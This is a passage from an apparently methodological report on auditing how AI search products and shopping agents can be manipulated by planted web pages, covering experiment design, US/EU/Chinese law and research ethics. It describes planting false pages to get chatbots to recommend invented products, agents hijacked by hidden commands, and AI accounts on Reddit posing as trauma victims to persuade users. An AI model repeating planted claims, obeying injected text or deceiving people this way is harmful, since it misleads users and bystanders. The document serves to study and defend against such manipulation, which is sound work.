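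In other cases, testing through the API will make manipulation look too weak. *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of mental-health questions, found that GPT-5.4-mini searched the web in only 50.3% of API requests. The model cited 31 domains in the whole study, while ChatGPT, the consumer product, cited 641 in English alone. If ChatGPT always searched and everything else were equal, a planted page would have about half as much effect in the API as in ChatGPT.

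No simple correction converts API results into chat results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* tested seven systems with web search switched off or, where that was not possible, with an instruction not to search. Scores were 3.4 points higher on average through the API than through the chat interface, and the two sets of system rankings had an average correlation of only 0.52. For five systems, adding published versions of the companies' hidden instructions to the API reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-4o showed more negative behaviour through the API than in the chat product, while GPT-5 showed less.

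An auditor who makes a claim about what users of a consumer product see should therefore test that product. The API is still useful for replay audits and for cheaply comparing many kinds of planted content, as long as the auditor reports that they tested the API.

### Deleted pages and public attention

A publishing site may remove a test page or hide it from everyone except the account that posted it. If 30% of the treated pages disappear before any search engine indexes them, a publication effect of 10 points falls to 7. The lower estimate is correct if the site would remove a manipulator's pages just as often, but it is too low if moderators noticed the pages only because the auditor had posted 50 similar articles from three new accounts.

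The auditor can check each page daily from a logged-out browser on another network and search for its exact title. The auditor should keep deleted pages in the main analysis, because dropping them would leave only the pages that escaped moderation, and should compare deletion rates between arms. If a site removes false pages more often than accurate ones, the difference in their effects reflects both the site's moderation and how the AI system treats the pages.

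Press coverage may lead an AI system to describe the experiment instead of endorsing the claim, as with the hot-dog page. But coverage also spreads the invented name, so mentions of it may rise. An auditor who counts only mentions could wrongly conclude that the manipulation is working better.

Comparing early and late pairs helps to reveal whether the audit has been recognised. The auditor randomly divides the pairs into waves and publishes the waves a few weeks apart. If the effect falls from one wave to the next, the auditor can repeat the latest questions from new accounts. If the effect then returns, this suggests that the provider was treating the old accounts differently. If it stays low, the product may have changed, or the test pages may have become recognisable.

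Unannounced holdout topics help to separate those last two explanations. The auditor runs some topics in the same way as the rest but tells nobody about them, including the provider, until the end. In this hypothetical audit, the effect was 15 points on all topics before the announcement:

| What happened after the announcement | Effect on announced topics | Effect on holdout topics |
|---|---|---|
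| Press coverage, or a fix aimed only at the known pages | 5 points | 15 points |
| A general improvement in the product | 5 points | 5 points |

The auditor can then distinguish the effect of press coverage from a narrow fix by reading the answers, since answers affected by coverage will often mention the experiment. The holdout topics need their own names, sites and writing style, or the provider could use the announced topics to find them. Holding back a quarter of the topics leaves fewer for the first report, and the auditor has to maintain the hidden pages for longer.

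### Realistic pages or openly labelled ones

The safest test page for human readers has a label at the top stating that its subject was invented for research. An AI system can also read this label and may reject the page's claims for that reason alone. The audit would then measure how well the system follows a warning that no manipulator would provide. Putting the same label on both pages in a pair keeps the comparison fair but does not solve this problem, because the label may suppress the effect in the treated arm while barely changing the control arm.

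The auditor can measure what the label does in a replay audit, where no member of the public will see the unlabelled pages. These recommendation rates are hypothetical:

| | Accurate page | Page with false claims | Effect of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 22% | 34% | 12 points |
| Research label | 20% | 23% | 3 points |

Here the measured effect is three-quarters smaller when the pages are labelled, so a live audit with labelled pages would be a poor measure of real manipulation. If the effects with and without the label were nearly equal, labelled pages would be good enough. The replay cannot show whether a label also changes how a search engine ranks the page.

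Hiding the label from software but not from people would fail with agents that read screenshots, and a search engine might treat the difference as a sign of a deceptive site. A label also protects only people who visit the page, since an AI answer may repeat the claim without it. Using harmless subjects reduces the risk to both visitors and people who read AI answers, but the auditor learns less about how systems handle health or finance. Whether an auditor may deceive the provider at all is a question of research ethics.

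### How long a result lasts

Even if an audit goes unnoticed, the product it tested may soon change. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* could not establish which model answered its logged-out ChatGPT questions. The page did not display a model name, and the researchers could not verify the one ChatGPT gave when asked. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the platform changed its algorithm without notice.

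A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked how often several GPT-5 models misbehaved in ChatGPT, in categories such as deceiving the user about tools. For the median category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. They note that changes to the hidden instructions and other adjustments may have contributed, and these also change the product an auditor is testing.

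Disclosure can make a result go out of date even sooner, because a responsible provider will try to fix what the auditor reports. Microsoft changed Bing after Nestaas and colleagues told it about their findings. The original result is still valid for its date, but the auditor needs a new test, including holdout topics, to find out whether the fix works on pages the provider has not seen.

Repeating a small set of pairs every month can show when a full audit is due, but it will detect only large changes. With 50 pairs, a treated-only share of 15% and a control-only share of 3%, the measured effect is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. If the monthly samples are independent, the difference between two months has a margin of about 16 points, so even if the effect disappeared completely, the monthly checks might not detect it.

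## What the law allows

Courts and regulators made most of the rules that apply to these audits with other people in mind, such as hackers, scrapers and sellers of fake reviews. The legal risk therefore depends on what the auditor does, because questioning a chatbot, sending an agent into a shop and publishing a false page fall under different rules. Permission for one does not extend to the others. This section describes the law as of early December 2026, mainly in the United States and the European Union, and is not legal advice.

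### Querying a product

An auditor who opens an account accepts the provider's terms of service, which form a contract. These terms commonly forbid users to extract answers automatically, evade usage limits or give false account details. OpenAI, for example, has barred automated extraction outside its API since at least 2023. An audit that sends thousands of questions through the chat window, or spreads them over several accounts to stay under a limit, may breach the contract even if every question is harmless. An audit through an API is less likely to breach the terms because providers sell API access for automated use, but the answers can differ from those that consumers see.

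The most likely penalty is a ban. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A ban can also leave an auditor who ran all the control questions first with nothing to compare them with. Running both halves of each pair close together limits the loss to the pairs still to come.

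A provider could also sue for breach of contract, even if its anti-hacking claim is weak. In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, doubted that the main US anti-hacking law covered the data company hiQ's copying of public LinkedIn profiles. But that November, a lower court held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake accounts, and hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment. A researcher who asks a few thousand questions would probably cause much less loss than hiQ, which had built a business on the data, and this should limit what a provider could recover.

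The anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also allows some victims to sue. Courts long disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms was enough to commit this crime.

The U.S. Supreme Court largely rejected that idea in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court reversed his conviction because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. It called the test "gates-up-or-down": a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. The majority added that the government's broader reading would criminalize using a pseudonym on Facebook, and in the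 same passage it cited a brief about online civil-rights testing.

But the Court did not say what counts as a gate. In its eighth footnote, it declined to decide whether only technical barriers matter or whether contracts and policies do too. The Congressional Research Service, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), sets out three possible readings:

- A written rule might count if it puts certain information off limits altogether, but not if it only restricts the user's purpose.
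- The test might be mostly technical, with written rules helping to show what a barrier such as a password is meant to do.
- A company might be able to withdraw a person's permission by sending a letter telling them to stop.

Under the third reading, an auditor who continues after receiving such a letter takes a much greater risk than one who has only broken the standard terms.

A trial court had already applied the law to an audit. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on hiring websites to see whether race or gender affected how the sites ranked candidates. They would label every profile and posting as fake, but the plan still broke the sites' rules against false information. Before starting, they and others, including Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, sued the government.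 In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, an early ruling in the case, the court compared their method to the paired tests researchers use in housing and employment.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the plan was not a crime under the CFAA. The government had argued that a homepage notice making access conditional on even a single term could be enough to create criminal liability. The judge replied that terms of service are long, changeable and often hard to find, and that the government's approach would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature".

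The judge said that breaking the terms might still have consequences under civil law, and did not decide what would happen after a cease-and-desist letter. *Sandvig v. Barr*, the ACLU of the District of Columbia's account of the case, calls the ruling a victory for the researchers but "just one judge's opinion". The court dismissed the case as moot, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling, though the reasoning in *Van Buren* makes it more persuasive.

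Under a 2022 U.S. Department of Justice policy, announced in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites is not enough by itself to justify CFAA charges, and neither is breaking an access rule in a site's terms. Federal prosecutors should also not charge good-faith security research, which the policy defines as testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm.

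That definition suits some manipulation audits better than others. An agent that a hidden command can take over fairly clearly has a security flaw, but a search product that gives too much weight to a false review may just have a quality problem. The policy also has no effect on civil suits or state computer laws, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. The department can change the policy without Congress, and the 2022 announcement is now in its archive, so an auditor should check the current version before relying on it.

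### Testing agents on other companies' sites

An agent test can involve a third company, the owner of the website the agent visits. The leading case is Amazon's suit against Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user.

According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Perplexity's Comet assistant runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for an item on Amazon, Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Amazon tried to block Comet and sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter. It then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law, and a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order keeping the assistant out of the store.

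The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4, 2026. It reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. In the court's view, the assistant is a tool and the CFAA applies to people. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

On August 18, Amazon petitioned for a rehearing by the full court, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on September 10, leaving the August ruling in place. That ruling concerned only the temporary order, and the judges sent the case back to the district court.

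The ruling gives Perplexity more protection than it gives an auditor, because in an audit the auditor is the user and therefore the person who accesses the shop. The judges' concern about criminal charges against users helps auditors, but McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that their decision was narrow. They did not rule on tort claims or on other kinds of agent. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote saying that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. He asks whether Amazon could bring contract or even computer-access claims against those users.

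The result could also depend on where the agent runs. Some agents use a browser on the provider's servers, which connect directly to the shop. The Ninth Circuit did not consider that arrangement, and WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid such direct connections. A researcher who builds an agent and runs it on a university server is both its operator and its user, and so could not argue that somebody else had accessed the site.

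These differences affect the choice of test site. The purpose-built websites that Ersoy and colleagues used involve no outside shop, so the auditor has only the agent provider's terms to consider. With a browser extension like the one in SusBench, the agent visits a real shop, so the shop's terms still apply. An auditor who has received a letter from the shop, or has to get past a technical block, would do better to move the test to a purpose-built site.

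### Publishing test pages

When an auditor publishes a page, the main legal questions are what it says and where it appears. Most publishing sites prohibit spam, fake accounts or undisclosed promotion, so posting test articles there may break their terms. The site can delete the articles and close the accounts. Publishing on the auditor's own website is legally simpler, but it may be a poor test of what a manipulator can achieve. In the Fudan study, the researchers' own site received no citations.

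The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, has had a specific rule against fake reviews since October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or who have not used the product. The rule covers reviews written by AI, and civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. It defines a business as someone who sells products or services, so it probably doesn't cover a university laboratory that invents a desk-lamp maker and sells nothing. It may cover a marketing company that runs the same test.

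The FTC can also act against deceptive practices in commerce more generally. EU and UK laws against fake consumer reviews likewise apply to traders. An invented product reduces the risk under all these rules, because nobody can buy it. A test that praises a real product is harder to defend, particularly if the product's maker paid for the study. An article that gives an invented lamp a false award is not a consumer review, but a first-person account by an invented customer is the kind of text that the review rules target. However, an audit that avoids such accounts cannot measure how well fake reviews work.

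Defamation law protects identifiable people and companies from false factual statements that damage their reputations. A company that does not exist has no reputation to damage, so praising an invented brand carries little risk. Three choices raise it:

- The invented name may belong to a real firm. Besides searching the web, the auditor should check company registers and trademarks.
- The page may make false claims about a real competitor, for example that its lamps overheat.
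- The AI system may attach a false claim to the wrong company, as Perplexity could have done when it mistook the invented firm in the Ahrefs test for Xiaomi.

The last of these is difficult to rule out, because the auditor does not write the AI system's answer. Keeping the false claims favourable to their subject limits the harm if a system confuses two names, but the audit then provides little evidence about smear campaigns, which are better studied by replay.

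China's rules are particularly relevant because much of the live testing has been on Chinese sites. Tang and colleagues explain that the country's Advertising Law requires advertisements to be identifiable as advertisements. A 2024 enforcement guide applies this to online content that promotes goods without an advertising label. In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then launched a campaign against misuse of AI applications. In the campaign's second phase, the regulator named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of "AI data poisoning".

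The authorities have so far acted against individual vendors and articles. An auditor who plants praise for an invented product on a Chinese platform does much the same thing as those vendors, and a moderator or official who sees the article cannot tell that it is part of a study. The Fudan researchers published their articles in April 2026, the month after the broadcast. Anyone planning a similar test now should first take local advice, especially if the test involves paying a vendor.

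### Why housing testers have a legal footing

Housing testers also pretend to be customers, but US law recognises what they do. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the company that ran two apartment complexes in Virginia told a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, that no apartments were available, but told a white tester that some were. The company argued that Coleman had lost nothing because she had never intended to rent.

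The Supreme Court disagreed. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. Congress had therefore given everyone a right to truthful information about housing, whether or not they wanted to move. The company had violated Coleman's right by lying to her, so she could sue. The white tester could not sue on the same basis, because he had been told the truth.

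Auditors of AI manipulation have no equivalent because no US statute gives the public a general right to AI answers free of third-party influence. If a planted page leads a chatbot to recommend a bad mattress to an auditor who was never going to buy one, the auditor has probably suffered no injury that a court would recognise. An audit of discrimination could be different. A tester might be able to rely on *Havens* if a landlord's AI agent gave them false information about available homes because of their race.

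The law on testing websites is unsettled, even when the test is for discrimination. In 2023, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether Deborah Laufer, who checked hotel websites for information about disabled access, could sue a hotel she did not plan to visit. It then dismissed the case as moot. The right to sue that *Havens* gives testers does not allow them to ignore a website's terms. Wilson and Mislove had to go to court to find out whether their discrimination audit would be a crime.

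### Safe harbours from companies

Since the law gives AI auditors no special status, researchers have asked companies for protection. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in two parts. The legal part would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The technical part would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by having an independent body approve researchers in advance. Both parts are needed because a company can stop a study by closing accounts, without suing anyone. The proposal covers querying and testing a company's systems, but not publishing false pages on other people's sites, which an AI company has no power to authorise.

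HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, put a similar idea into practice in January 2026. Organisations that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agree to treat such research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to exempt researchers from some restrictive terms. They also agree to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work.

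The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. According to HackerOne's participant guide, *Safe Harbor*, each programme has to switch on the AI version, and switching it on does not change which systems researchers may test. An older safe harbour, for conventional security research, is on by default in new programmes. An auditor who sees a HackerOne badge should check which of the two it refers to, and whether the search product or agent is in scope. If the badge refers to the AI version and the product is in scope, the framework covers querying it, but does not permit anyone to publish on Reddit or send an agent through Amazon.

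Company bounty programmes are narrower. In March, OpenAI (2026) introduced a safety programme that rewards reports of third-party text that reliably hijacks an agent into taking harmful actions or leaking a user's data. The attack must work at least 50% of the time, so one that succeeded in 30% of runs would not qualify, even though it could affect many users. A false product claim that misled ChatGPT's search would not clearly qualify, however often it worked. Tests of the connections between agents and outside tools must also comply with the terms of any third parties.

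Bounty rules are separate from legal protection, and OpenAI's announcement includes no promise that researchers won't be sued or lose their accounts. It also lists ways to bypass anti-automation controls and account restrictions as flaws to report, so an auditor who used them to collect more answers might be exploiting what OpenAI regards as a vulnerability. The programme supports some testing of agents, but it doesn't give general permission for large-scale querying or any permission to publish.

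### The Copyright Office's refusal

Researchers have also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office recommends exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, it considered an exemption for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy, including tests for bias and harmful output.

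The Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption in October 2024. It found that the obstacles researchers had described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as account bans and terms of service, and not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have removed them. The decision left auditors with no new protection for querying or publishing, but it does not mean that querying a chatbot breaks copyright law. Exemptions last three years, so supporters can make their case again in the next round, which will set the exemptions that start in October 2027.

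### Researcher access in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest services to give researchers data. Under Article 40, approved researchers can apply through a national regulator for a service's internal data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or elections. A separate provision gives qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

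These duties apply to services that the Commission has designated, which now include ChatGPT. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission classed it as a Very Large Online Search Engine on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Google Search and Bing have had the same status since 2023.

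Article 40 could give approved researchers records of which pages ChatGPT retrieved for a sample of questions, so they could calculate retrieval rates instead of guessing them from citations. The Commission also designated Reddit in August, so researchers could ask for data on how quickly it removes coordinated posts. The DSA also requires designated services to consider how intentional manipulation affects the risks they assess. A campaign promoting a fake cancer treatment would probably be easier to present as a systemic risk than one promoting a mattress.

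However, Article 40 gives access to data and does not authorize experiments. Nothing in it permits a researcher to publish false pages. It also does not clearly permit an auditor to send ChatGPT thousands of automated questions, because the answer to a private question may not count as public data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT.

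In July 2025, the EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most advanced models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service.

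This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it covers fewer people and subjects. The companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the commitments concern systemic risks from the most powerful models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The code lists "harmful manipulation", but the term refers to models manipulating people and doesn't cover outsiders who manipulate models. Selected evaluators therefore have some protection for querying, while an uninvited auditor of product recommendations has little. Neither has any protection for publishing.

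| Protection | Covers querying? | Covers publishing? |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy | Partly, against federal computer-crime charges | Only opening a fictitious account, not what the page says |
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | Yes, where a company adopts it | No |
| HackerOne framework | Yes, for systems in an adopter's scope | No |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Rewards some agent tests, without promising legal protection | No |
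| US Copyright Office decision | No | No |
| DSA Article 40 | Provides data, with no clear right to run queries | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for selected evaluators of the most powerful models | No |

An auditor can also ask the provider or website owner for written permission, which is the most direct way to reduce the contractual risk. But a provider who knows about an audit may recognise it. One compromise is to agree on the dates, the maximum traffic and an emergency contact, while keeping the questions, page addresses and invented names secret.

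## What research ethics requires

A researcher who sends an employer a fictitious application deceives someone who never agreed to take part in a study. Gaddis and Crabtree (2021) write in *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* that many professional codes allow this only if the research would be impossible without deception and does the subjects minimal harm.

Defenders of hiring audits say the audits meet both conditions. Riach and Rich (2004) argue in *Deceptive field experiments of discrimination* that people in markets often mislead one another, that discrimination does serious social harm, and that audits measure it more accurately than other methods. Employers who answer a survey may hide their prejudices or be unaware of them, and recruiters who know about a test may behave differently. Zschirnt (2016) concludes in *Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing* that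 careful correspondence tests are ethical, but also cites professional guidance that treats covert research as a last resort.

A hiring audit places a small burden on each employer, but it may also burden other people. Gaddis and Crabtree, who defend audits, acknowledge that a fictitious applicant may take a callback from a real one. They add that a batch of emails about one policy could give officials a false idea of what voters want. *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* (Desposato 2018) reports a survey in which scholars and members of the public reacted badly to deception and missing consent. By contrast, *Using citizen voice to evaluate experiments on politicians* found that UK citizens' support for such experiments did not depend on whether researchers used false identities. That survey concerned experiments on powerful people. AI companies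 are powerful too, but a live audit of their systems could mislead people who mostly have little power.

In *Auditing ethics*, Crabtree and Dhima (2022) argue that anyone weighing the harms of an audit must also consider what researchers could learn by other means. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) avoided deception in their hiring study, *Incentivized Resume Rating*. Employers rated résumés they knew were hypothetical, and in return the researchers matched them with real job seekers. AI auditors have an even closer substitute, because a replay audit can show a model the same false page without publishing it. The argument that researchers have no other way to find out therefore justifies less in an AI audit. It applies mainly to whether the live product will find a false page and what answer it will then give users.

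### Who bears the cost

A hiring audit mainly deceives the employer it studies, whereas a live AI audit studies a company's software and may deceive bystanders who use it. Suppose people ask an AI search product 2,000 questions a day about desk lamps, and a false page planted by the researchers gets an invented brand recommended in 2% of the answers. After 30 days, 1,200 answers will have recommended a lamp that nobody can buy. Most of those users will lose a few minutes, but the same number of answers recommending a fake medicine could do serious harm.

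Auditors can't avoid misleading other users just by designing the test better, because when they successfully manipulate the answer to an ordinary question, anyone else who asks it also gets the false answer. Questions that name an invented brand are much safer, since almost nobody except the auditor will ask them, but auditors learn less from them about what a manipulator could gain.

Competitors are harmed too, since some of the 1,200 answers might otherwise have recommended an honest company's lamp. Journalists and researchers may repeat the claim in their own work. Moderators of publishing sites have to deal with the posts, sometimes in large numbers. Before their main experiment, the Fudan researchers tested how easy it was to publish on 22 platforms, and their plan for that test allowed up to 1,320 posts (22 platforms × 3 accounts × 20 posts).

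Gaddis and Crabtree point out that a larger hiring audit takes up more people's time, while a smaller one may be too weak to detect anything. In an AI audit, asking a product more questions has almost no effect on the public, but publishing more pages, or leaving them up longer, increases the number of people who may see a false claim. Yet an auditor usually learns more from new topics, which require new pages, than from repeated questions about old ones.

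Butler and Desposato (2022), in *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, suggest that researchers donate time or money to the communities their audits may affect, commit to the donation in advance and publish proof of it. They expect this to discourage unnecessarily large studies. An AI auditor could pay for moderation on the sites that host the test pages, but could not compensate users who received false answers, because the auditor would not know who they were, though the provider might.

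### The invented disease

The fake eye disease bixonimania shows how far a false claim can spread. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented it to test whether language models would repeat fabricated medical information. In early 2024, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The papers blamed blue light from screens for sore, darkened eyelids.

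As precautions, Osmanovic Thunström consulted an ethics adviser, chose a condition that was not dangerous, and gave it a name that doctors should find absurd because "mania" is a psychiatric term (ThePrint, *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it*, 2026). The fake papers' lead author has a name that translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked Starfleet Academy, and one paper stated that "this entire paper is made up".

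By mid-April 2024, chatbots were presenting the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000, and Google's Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist. Some questions named the disease, but others only described eyelid discolouration from blue light. ThePrint links the answers to the models' training data, but the delay was only a few weeks, so web search is a more likely explanation. The first preprint is dated April 26, so the earliest answers may have drawn on the blog posts alone.

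The disease appeared in the medical journal Cureus that November. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) covers 250 patients with periorbital melanosis, or dark circles around the eyes. It describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and says research on the mechanism is under way. Cureus retracted the article on March 30, 2026, 16 months after publishing it. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the editorial staff lost confidence in the work's accuracy or origin because three of its references were irrelevant, including one to a fictitious disease. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagree with the decision.

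Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check that the authors had probably asked an AI system for rare conditions and had not read the paper it suggested. If she is right, the jokes and disclaimers made no difference because they could warn only people who opened the preprints. Choosing a mild condition was a better safeguard, because it limited the harm even to people who believed the AI's answer. Still, someone with an eye infection might have blamed a screen and delayed treatment.

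Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, asks whether the preprints should have stayed online. The server has since taken them down. This keeps new readers from finding them, but it also removes the disclaimers, while the claim survives in copies and in other people's writing. When a test ends, an auditor would do better to replace each page with a notice, at the same address, that its subject was invented. AI search can then find the correction the same way it found the claim. After the journal Nature reported on bixonimania in April 2026, several AI systems began to give corrected answers.

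### The Fudan safeguards

Liu and colleagues took more steps to limit and repair the effects of their live tests. They excluded health, finance, politics, public safety and content aimed at vulnerable people. They deleted the posts on their own accounts within four weeks of the end of each phase, and labelled as research any they could still edit. They watched for other sites repeating the material and later asked all ten AI products about the topics again.

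The researchers sent each of the ten providers a report with their findings and suggested defences. Six acknowledged it: the providers of Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI search.

The researchers had less control over the 13 posts they bought from a GEO vendor. The vendor had used its own accounts, so the researchers could only ask the vendor and the publishing sites to delete the posts, then record which ones remained accessible. The posts described an invented research technique and made no claims about health or safety, so any that remain will probably do little harm. An auditor who buys placements should agree with the vendor beforehand on how they will be removed, or assume they are permanent.

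The articles about whether AI will replace junior programmers could have done more harm than those on the other main topics. They added invented statistics to a real debate, and a student choosing a career might have believed them. Liu and colleagues considered the topic acceptable because the articles gave no prescriptive advice and made no claims about identifiable people. But a distinctive phrase would have worked as a marker without the invented statistics.

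Liu and colleagues designed the study with reference to the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for research on information technology. They do not report any review by an ethics board.

### Linux and Reddit

Two earlier experiments drew strong criticism because researchers experimented on a community without asking anyone who could speak for it. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted a few code changes with hidden flaws to the Linux operating system, using false names, to test whether its maintainers would accept them. The researchers say they pointed out the flaws before any of the changes became part of Linux. In April 2021, after receiving more changes they distrusted from the university, the maintainers suspended its contributions and began rechecking hundreds of earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

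Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, a language model first inferred the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts.

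The researchers told the moderators only afterwards. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments but argued that disclosure would have made an important study impossible. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators replied, in a statement that appears in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), that OpenAI had studied the persuasiveness of its models using a downloaded copy of the forum. This method, equivalent to a replay audit, avoided deceiving the original posters but could not show whether they would have changed their minds.

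Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the Zurich study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Another critic, Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish.

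The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), describes what she would have checked before approving such a study. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge likely to be gained should justify the loss of consent. The researchers should tell participants what happened as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. A study of a community also needs permission from its authorities, in this case the moderators.

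A live AI audit about desk lamps could meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, because the auditor cannot find and debrief the users who received a false answer. This is a reason to limit risk more strictly than in a study that can debrief everyone.

Hurst's point about permission also applies here, perhaps more strongly than in the Linux case. The Minnesota researchers were studying how the maintainers reviewed code, whereas an AI auditor who posts on Reddit is using its moderators' work to test another company's product. The auditor can ask the moderators for permission without telling the AI provider. If they agree to leave the posts up, the audit will no longer measure ordinary moderation, and the auditor should report this.

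Moderators may refuse permission. The moderators of Change My View said they would have refused if asked, although one told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. An auditor who expects a refusal should choose another site or use replay rather than go ahead without asking.

### What an ethics board may miss

US federal rules on human research generally apply when researchers obtain information about living people by interacting with them or by using identifiable private data. An auditor who publishes a page and records ChatGPT's answers collects information about software, so an ethics board may decide that the rules don't apply. The Minnesota researchers did not seek approval at first because they did not think they were studying people. Their university's board later agreed, even though the experiment had deceived the maintainers and taken up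 their time.

A board can also recognise that a study involves people and still fail to protect them. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Zurich's ethics committee warned that the Reddit study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not legally binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

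Auditors should tell the ethics board who might read, repeat or host a test page, who might lose money because of it, and whose data they will collect. They should return to the board if the test pages or topics change. Gaddis and Crabtree note that boards cannot see other audits of the same people, and they propose a central register. For AI audits, the register would have to be confidential, like the audit plans. Teams could also use it to keep their test pages out of each other's control runs.

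### Consent when the agent belongs to someone else

An auditor who tests agents that strangers send to a website collects information about those strangers, such as what they want to buy and where they live. The test could also cost them money. Using an agent does not mean they have agreed to take part in research.

Recruiting volunteers would solve most of this problem. They could agree that their agents might encounter test pages over the next month, without being told which ones. Citing the philosopher Sissela Bok, a commenter on Retraction Watch's article similarly proposed asking a Reddit community in advance whether it would accept a certain type of deception. But volunteers may watch their agents more closely than other people do, so the audit might understate the ordinary effect of a manipulative page.

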